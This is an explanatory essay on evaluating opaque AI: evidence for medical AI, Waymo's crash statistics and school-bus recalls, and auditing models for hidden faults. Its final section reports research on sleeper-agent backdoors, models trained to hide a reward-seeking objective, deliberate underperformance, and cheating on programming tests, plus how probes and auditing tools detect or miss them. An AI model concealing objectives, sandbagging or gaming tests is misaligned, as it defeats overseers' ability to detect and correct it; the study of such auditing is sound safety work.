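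Buijsman describes experiments in which accuracy was lost in this way. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. A control group without AI was right 55.5% of the time. Another group, which could revise its answers after seeing the output of a system that was 86% accurate, was right only 53.9% of the time. When participants in this group disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

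People can also rely on a system too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose AI was 75% accurate. Neither experiment involved doctors, so the size of these effects in a hospital is uncertain.

The same research gives only limited evidence that explanations solve this problem. Common kinds, such as scores for how much each input mattered, made little or no difference to people's decisions, but a few studies found better results when researchers designed the explanation to make the AI's answer easier to check. Hatherley and colleagues give good reasons why a readable but less accurate model could be better for patients, but they do not cite a trial that shows this.

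Buijsman's own solution is to change the AI's role. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either reading suggested cancer, the patient had further tests. Screening became more sensitive and took less work. The AI did not influence the radiologist's reading, and doctors based the final diagnosis on tests they could explain.

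### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Babic and colleagues compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it and other experts have examined it. A doctor could trust an opaque model in the same way.

The comparison with drugs works only if there is similar evidence for medical AI. In a controlled drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare what happens to them. Many AI models have only retrospective accuracy figures, which measure how often the outputs match the labels in old records, not whether anyone would have received better care. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) route. Under 510(k), a maker must show that its device is substantially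 equivalent to one already on sale, and can usually do so without a clinical trial.

Véliz and colleagues give an example of harm that accuracy figures can hide. Suppose an algorithm reports that a tumour is dangerous, surgeons remove it, and the patient does well. If the tumour would never have caused any trouble, the operation was unnecessary, but it looks like a success in the record. Only a randomised trial would reveal the problem, by showing that patients did no better with the algorithm than without it.

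Aspirin also works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Developers can freeze a model to prevent this, but the conditions in which it is used may still change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the risk falls, the model will start to overdiagnose patients there. The results of a trial run before the closure would no longer reflect the model's accuracy.

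None of this refutes London, who asked for trials of patient outcomes and continued checks. But it means a company cannot use the example of aspirin to defend a model that has only a test score.

### The Open-Box Fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to credit, hiring, criminal justice and other fields. They accept that knowing how a model works is useful evidence about whether to deploy it, but call it a fallacy to make that knowledge the deciding condition.

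They argue that people do not need an explanation when they can check the outputs in some other way. An explanation is also not enough, because people may understand a model perfectly and still use it for the wrong task, with nobody watching for errors or responsible for them. They add that understanding a fault may not allow engineers to correct it, and they cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between what a model's internals revealed about hazards and what its outputs reflected.

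Konrad and colleagues draw a comparison with surgeons, though they say they are comparing institutions and not claiming that AI resembles a human expert. A medical board licenses a surgeon on the basis of training, examinations and supervised practice, without a theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches each decision. Afterwards, hospitals monitor results, patients can sue, and the board can withdraw the licence.

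That caution is necessary because examiners can assume more about a person than about a model, as with Sifakis's driving test. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that medical examinations may ask about the mechanisms of disease, so licensing involves some questions about reasons. A surgeon's mistakes also affect only that surgeon's patients, whereas a fault in a widely sold model can recur in every hospital that uses it. These differences are reasons to demand more of the institutions around an AI model than of those around a surgeon.

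The proposal sets six requirements for a particular use of a model, not for the model in general, partly because ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment with management consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those who did not.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
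|---|---|---|
| Approval for a defined use | Ability varies between similar tasks | Share of real queries that fall within the approved use |
| Independent checks | The developer's own evidence may be incomplete or biased | A way to check each output |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | A statistically valid plan to detect failures |
| Accountability | Nobody may take responsibility for harm | A named responsible party |
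| A right to contest | Affected people notice errors that evaluators miss | An appeal process, with response times and results |
| Revocation | New evidence may not lead to any action | Set triggers for withdrawal and a named decision-maker |

Konrad and colleagues call the resulting measure Verification Coverage. An assessor gives each requirement a 1 if it is present and properly documented, and a 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

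VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alarm meets five of the six requirements but has no monitoring plan. Its average score would be 5/6, but its minimum is 0, so the hospital may not use the alarm until there is a plan. Neither a high benchmark score nor a detailed account of the model's internals can make up for the missing plan. If the minimum is 1, the responsible institution may consider the model but can still refuse it.

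The rule would be demanding in practice. Konrad and colleagues rated existing arrangements in five fields as high, medium or low on each requirement, and every field rated low on at least one. Medicine rated low only on monitoring after release, while criminal justice rated low on independent checks, monitoring, the right to contest and revocation. They describe these ratings as illustrative, not as measurements. Much would also depend on who decides that a requirement deserves a 1, since a barely adequate monitoring plan would get the same score as an excellent one.

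They agree with critics of accuracy that test scores alone are not enough. Behavioural evaluation is necessary, they say, but a model can pass a benchmark and then get worse after release, or make a mistake that the affected person has no way to challenge. Verification Coverage is meant to be reported alongside accuracy figures, not to replace them, and it sets no minimum accuracy.

They also concede that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden aim, which a model might pursue while its outputs look normal. They call inspection necessary where it is the only reliable signal. Their claim that explanation is unnecessary therefore applies to uses where people can adequately check the outputs by other means.

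Konrad and colleagues would forbid AI to make consequential decisions by itself in fields where no such check exists, but would still let it advise a named, accountable person. The experiments with hotel reviews and recruiters suggest that this person may ignore good advice or stop paying attention. A hospital that chose this option would need to test how well its doctors decide with the model's help.

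## Self-driving cars: judging safety by miles driven

Defenders of opaque medical AI want evidence of what happens to patients, not just a score on old records. Similar evidence exists for self-driving cars, because researchers can count their crashes on public roads and compare them with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to support some safety claims but not others, mainly because deaths are much rarer than injuries.

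### How many miles it takes

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier. Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by then.

The calculation is the one behind the rule of three. If F is the human death rate per mile, a fleet can show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier by driving n miles without a death, where (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives

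n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. The 275 million miles are enough only if no deaths occur. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

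Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over five billion miles, one would expect about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the fleet's rate, a gap of 11. But a count that averages 43 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 (the square root of 43), and a test at 95% confidence needs a gap of 1.645 standard deviations, which is also about 11. Five billion miles is therefore roughly where the improvement starts to stand out from chance. The general formula is

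n = λ × (1.645/(H − λ))²

where λ is the fleet's true death rate per mile and H is the human one. Even then, the fleet would have only an even chance of passing the test, because its count will come out above its own average about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, 1.645 becomes 2.487 and the distance rises to 11 billion miles. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are especially hard to show. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

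Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

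Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic, because they were calculated as if the death rate for human drivers were fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars had become safer. They concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. Counting crashes shortens the test to around a million miles, but it assumes that about the same share of crashes will be fatal as with human drivers. That might not hold if driverless cars crash in different ways.

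### What Waymo's record shows

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

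Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
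|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

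To build the human baseline, the researchers used police crash records and state estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. Because crash rates differ within a city, they gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a crash with a Waymo car usually adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

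The researchers raised the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles because, by a federal estimate, police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%.

The baseline does not adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them makes sense for a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo car and a sober, attentive taxi driver would want a different comparison. There is no public data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel. Comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, is a partial check. In an insurance study of about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars of recent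 model years.

These rates depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with the reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot measure how often either group crashes.

The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average human drivers on similar streets. It does not yet support a claim about deaths, and Waymo makes no statistical claim about them. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if there had been none, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required to support such a claim. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways,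 country roads, motorcycles and lorries.

A large safety improvement may not take billions of miles to demonstrate. Suppose Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they have cut injury crashes. After 580 million miles, they would have roughly an 87% chance of showing a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo said in an earlier update that its cars drove over four million miles a week. At that pace, they would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, but it would take more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement.

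### The school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

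Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

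None of these violations affected the figures in Waymo's safety record, because those figures count crashes. In the railway example, by contrast, the data included the errors on night images, although an average hid them. If a Waymo car had injured a child during one of the violations, the number of injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 184. A more useful measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo cars passed illegally, but the recall report does not include the number they encountered.

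Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district in Texas had reported 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had offered reassurance about updates. Education Week (2026) reported in January that violations in Austin had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of those nine occurred before the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause.

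At least one later incident happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

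Human drivers also break this law, and Waymo's cars may not break it more often than they do. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall. But the five drivers each made their own decision, while a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once.

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it had improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. The query does not establish that the fix failed,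 and NHTSA has not yet explained the later incidents.

A rise in violations alerted Waymo's engineers to a problem. Their explanation, however, refers to the software's internal assessment that the car was in the way, which outside observers could not have seen by counting cars passing buses. The explanation was useful for designing a repair, but it did not guarantee that the repair would cover every cause.

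### Updates, new cities and weather

If a car has driven some distance without a failure, an observer who knows nothing else can give only even odds that it will drive the same distance again without one, and only if the car and its surroundings stay the same. The August release changed the car. According to Waymo, a fault first appeared with that release, so the more than 100 million miles driven before it could not have revealed the fault.

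Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few in each group for precise comparisons. It notes that most of the miles are recent, since the fleet has grown. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

Suppose a release is in use for ten weeks at four million miles a week. Human drivers would have about eight crashes with serious injuries or deaths over those 40 million miles. If the release had none, the rule of three would put its rate at least 64% below theirs. That result is useful for that release, but it comes only after the public has shared the road with it for ten weeks. Human drivers at the national rate would cause less than half a death on average over the same distance, so we could learn almost nothing about the release's death rate from a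 record with no deaths.

Evidence from new cities is more encouraging. In Waymo's baseline, the injury crash rate for human drivers varies from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. This suggests its performance carries over between cities, at least among the five in the comparison.

However, none of those cities gets much snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Adding either would be a distribution shift, and the present record cannot show how safe the cars would be under it. Heavy rain has already exposed a weakness. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross.

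### Simulated miles

Kalra and Paddock suggested simulation as one way to supplement road tests. A simulator can repeat dangerous situations that a car rarely encounters on the road. To turn the results into a crash rate, engineers multiply how often each situation arises per mile by the chance that the car crashes in it, then add up the products.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car hits the child once in every 1,000 such cases. That is one collision per billion miles of driving. In a simulator, engineers could stage the scene 100,000 times, see about 100 collisions, and estimate the one-in-1,000 figure to within about 20%. They would still need road data to know how often children run out.

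This works only if the simulated sensors and people are realistic. If real children move less predictably than simulated ones, the true chance of a collision might be one in 200, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The list of situations must also be complete. Testers who never imagined that a car might drive on because it seemed to be blocking a school bus might leave out the conditions that cause this.

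Waymo used simulation to address the lack of data on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the cars could prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But human drivers had caused every crash in the sample, so the study could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would have.

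### Borrowing evidence from earlier miles

Bayesian methods let an assessor use an old record as a starting belief about a new city or release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies a related idea from insurance to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. A simple version counts each old mile as a fraction w of a new one:

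estimated rate = (w × old crashes + new crashes)/(w × old miles + new miles)

Suppose Waymo enters a snowy city and has ten injury crashes in its first five million miles, or 2.0 per million. Its old record is 183 in 271.3 million, or about 0.67 per million. If each old mile counts as much as a new one (w = 1), the estimate for the new city is 0.70. If each counts a tenth as much, the estimate is 0.88, and if the old miles count for nothing, it is 2.0. An assessor who assumes that snow makes little difference would set w near 1 and hardly notice the problem. The old miles contain no snow, so the assessor has to choose w from knowledge of how the car works and how the new conditions differ.

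Aircraft certifiers can draw more confidence from a failure-free record because they have also examined the software, but nobody has shown that a similar examination could justify such confidence in a learned driving system. Waymo decides whether to release software based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process and argues that good results should increase confidence in future releases and new cities. The process makes this inference more plausible than mileage alone would, but Waymo says it evaluates every release this way, and the August 2025 release still reached the road.

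## Hidden faults: auditing a model with and without access to its internals

After a software release in August 2025, Waymo cars that handled ordinary traffic well sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The bus acted much like a trigger, an input feature that is rare or absent in tests and switches a model to different behaviour. Triggers can arise by accident, but someone who controls a model's training can also plant one, choosing a feature that testers are unlikely to try. Researchers have planted such faults in their own models to see whether auditors can find them and whether inspecting the model's internals helps.

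### How a model behaves well until the trigger appears

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They called such models sleeper agents. As Barez and colleagues recount, standard safety training did not remove the fault. In this experiment, adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them, often taught the model to hide the fault better.

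The fault probably survived because training changes a model's weights in response to its outputs. The model already behaved well without the trigger, so training would have done little to change the part of the network that responded to 2024.

Tests fail for a similar reason. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes a model with a trigger as

f(x) = g(x, z(x))

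where z(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. When z is 0, the model gives exactly the outputs that a safe model would give. Tests without the trigger therefore produce the same results for both models, however many tests there are.

The same description fits faults that nobody planted. A developer might test a language model mostly on polite prompts and then release it to people who write abusively. A car maker might test a self-driving car on very few snowy roads and sell it to someone who drives in snow every day.

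### How many tests it takes to find a trigger

If a share ε of test inputs contain the trigger, it takes about 3/ε independent tests to have a 95% chance of finding it (the rule of three).

| Share of test inputs with the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million |

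These figures also assume that the tester notices the bad behaviour when it happens. A grader could easily overlook a subtle security flaw in a long program.

Srivastava also calculates how wrong a tester's estimate of the danger must be. Suppose a model does harm whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. The trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in one real input in ten, so the model will do harm in 10% of real use, compared with 0% for a safe model. After 10,000 random tests, there is about a 90% chance that no trigger has come up, in which case the tester can't tell this model from the safe one.

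Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the tester's average error must be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where m is the number of tests, δ is the share of real inputs with the trigger, and L is how much the trigger raises the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example δ is 0.1 and L is 1, so the error is at least 2.3 percentage points after 10,000 tests. It is still at least 2.1 points after 16,000 tests, and the bound falls to 0.12 points only after 300,000.

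The bound understates the tester's minimum error. A tester who has seen no trigger and wants to limit the possible error would guess 5%, which is five points too high for the safe model and five too low for the other. One step in Srivastava's proof halves the bound unnecessarily, so the true minimum after 10,000 tests is about 4.5 points.

### Two limits of the proof

The tester in that calculation draws inputs at random, whereas a real auditor chooses them and learns from the answers. Srivastava has a separate bound for an auditor who does this:

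(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers this comes to about two in a million, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, so even a clever auditor has no pattern to follow. But such triggers are on average just as rare in real use as in tests, so the model would do very little harm. The bound therefore does not show that a careful auditor would miss a fault that is common in real use, such as the car failing in snow, which an auditor who suspected it could test for.

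Srivastava uses cryptography to get a stronger result. If whoever supplies the real inputs has a secret key and can put a trigger in every one of them, an auditor with realistic computing power but no key has almost no chance of producing a trigger. This relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the auditor being unable to run the model's trigger check separately. The setup describes a determined saboteur well, but it has little to do with a car driving in snow.

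The comparison with inspection is also uneven. Srivastava's white-box tester has a probe that reports whether the trigger has switched the model's behaviour. The probe's quality γ is its detection rate plus its rate of correct all-clears, minus 1. To estimate the rate of harm to within r, with a probability η of being further out, it is enough to collect

(18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

inputs from the tests and as many from real use. If the probe is right 95% of the time in both directions, an estimate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.2 million of each.

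In this example, the tester without a probe was held back by having no inputs from real use, rather than by having no access to the model's internals. One real input in ten contains the trigger, so 29 of them would give the tester a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Using the same statistical inequality as Srivastava, about 18,400 would be enough to estimate the rate of harm to within one percentage point, as long as the tester could recognise harmful outputs.

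Another weakness of the white-box proof is that it treats every test input as evidence of how the model behaves when the trigger is present, though only about 12 of the 1.2 million inputs would contain it. Srivastava acknowledges that all the bounds concern deliberately constructed worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

### What probes can detect

Researchers could test inspection on the sleeper agents because they knew these models had a fault, which safety training had failed to remove. Barez and colleagues report that in 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to predict whether the trigger had activated the fault. The probes achieved an AUC above 0.99.

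A probe with an AUC above 0.99 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of triggers and gives a false alarm on 1% of other inputs. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a million inputs will include ten triggers and set off about 10,000 false alarms. If one in ten contains it, the probe will catch 99,000 triggers in the same million inputs and raise 9,000 false alarms. The probe is therefore much more useful for a fault that is common in real use than for a rare one.

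A probe of this kind also reads only the activations that an input produces, so it has nothing to detect unless a test input contains the trigger. The auditor still needs to find the trigger first. Such probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to deciding whether to release it.

Some planted faults escape inspection too. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could plant a fault that no practical procedure would find, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, and it concerns only finding the fault in advance, so people might still notice harmful outputs once the fault is triggered. But it shows that full access doesn't, in general, guarantee that an auditor will find every fault.

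### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even where high-scoring responses were not what people wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

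The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This fits the 2024 argument by Stephen Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors with access to the internals can search for bad behaviour more efficiently, interpret the model's computations and retrain it to see what emerges. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information from outside the model, such as its documentation and training data.

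We can't tell from the game how much inspecting the internals contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Someone might find an objective by searching that data without looking at any activations. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game from 2025, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors could not identify these models with black-box access alone.

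### A benchmark in which behavioural tools did better

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. They gave each copy of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

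The agent could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
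| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Auditor alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural, but they worked well only when a second AI model produced many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by three to four points. On the hardest models, which combined the stronger training with behaviour learned from conversations, no tool, with or without access to internals, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

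Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Inspection helped an auditing agent find this behaviour in one of them. Using ordinary chat, the agent found it in one audit out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight audits out of 16. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

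In another case, only a behavioural tool helped the auditing agent; the tools that used the model's internals did not. The model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool had the model write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

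The agent sometimes failed to follow up on a useful clue from a tool. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answer only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder's output included features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. This suggests that the benchmark partly measures the agent's skill. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may get more from the same tools.

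The benchmark may also overstate how well inspection works. Its models learned their behaviours through brief, narrow training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to see.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested inspection on faults that arose naturally. An AI investigator read language models' answers to real users' prompts, picked out surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause.

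In one case, a model had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation had randomNum(10, 2) returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The original names apparently caused the error. A complete investigation like this one cost about one or two dollars and needed no access to the model's internals.

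Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read activations, including a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. A second AI model, the predictor, was given a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was 15 points or less. The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one tool.

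None of the three tools improved the predictions. This was true for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than the agent in AuditBench, spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. A weak agent is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool describes activations in plain language, and its descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. With a planted behaviour, an auditor can look for ideas in the activations that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word the model is hiding. A natural fault, however, usually comes from something already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

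Defenders of these tools often say the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. In each case, a language model could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The experiment has limits. The predictor could not alter activations and watch the effect, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The three tools all read activations, so the result provides little evidence about methods that trace how a model's parts work together. Every behaviour in the experiment also had a cause that someone could check by editing the prompt. Auditors most need inspection where no such check exists, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised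 that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard the failure as a bad sign for those harder cases, but they did not test them.

The tools can also develop faults of their own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that avoided saying a secret word. A general activation oracle could still recover the word from their activations, but oracles that researchers had trained further on one of these models could learn to miss that model's secret word. An auditor who relies on such a tool therefore has to test the tool as well as the model.

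### From finding a fault to correcting it

Konrad and colleagues cited a 53-point gap between a model's internals and its outputs, which comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, 400 patient descriptions or messages from patients. Doctors judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of these (45.1%) in its answers. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

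The 53-point gap is the difference between 98.2 and 45.1, which measure different things. The first is the probe's AUC of 0.982 written as a percentage, which describes how well the probe ranks cases, while the second is the percentage of hazards that the model caught. A fairer comparison would use the same false alarm rate for both. The model wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless cases. At that rate, any classifier with an AUC of 0.982 must catch at least 88% of hazards, so the gap is still at least 43 points.

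Much of that gap came from how the researchers marked the answers. A program searched each answer for preset phrases and could miss advice in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. With a better program, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9%. If the model's false alarms did not fall, the gap would then be at least about 15 points.

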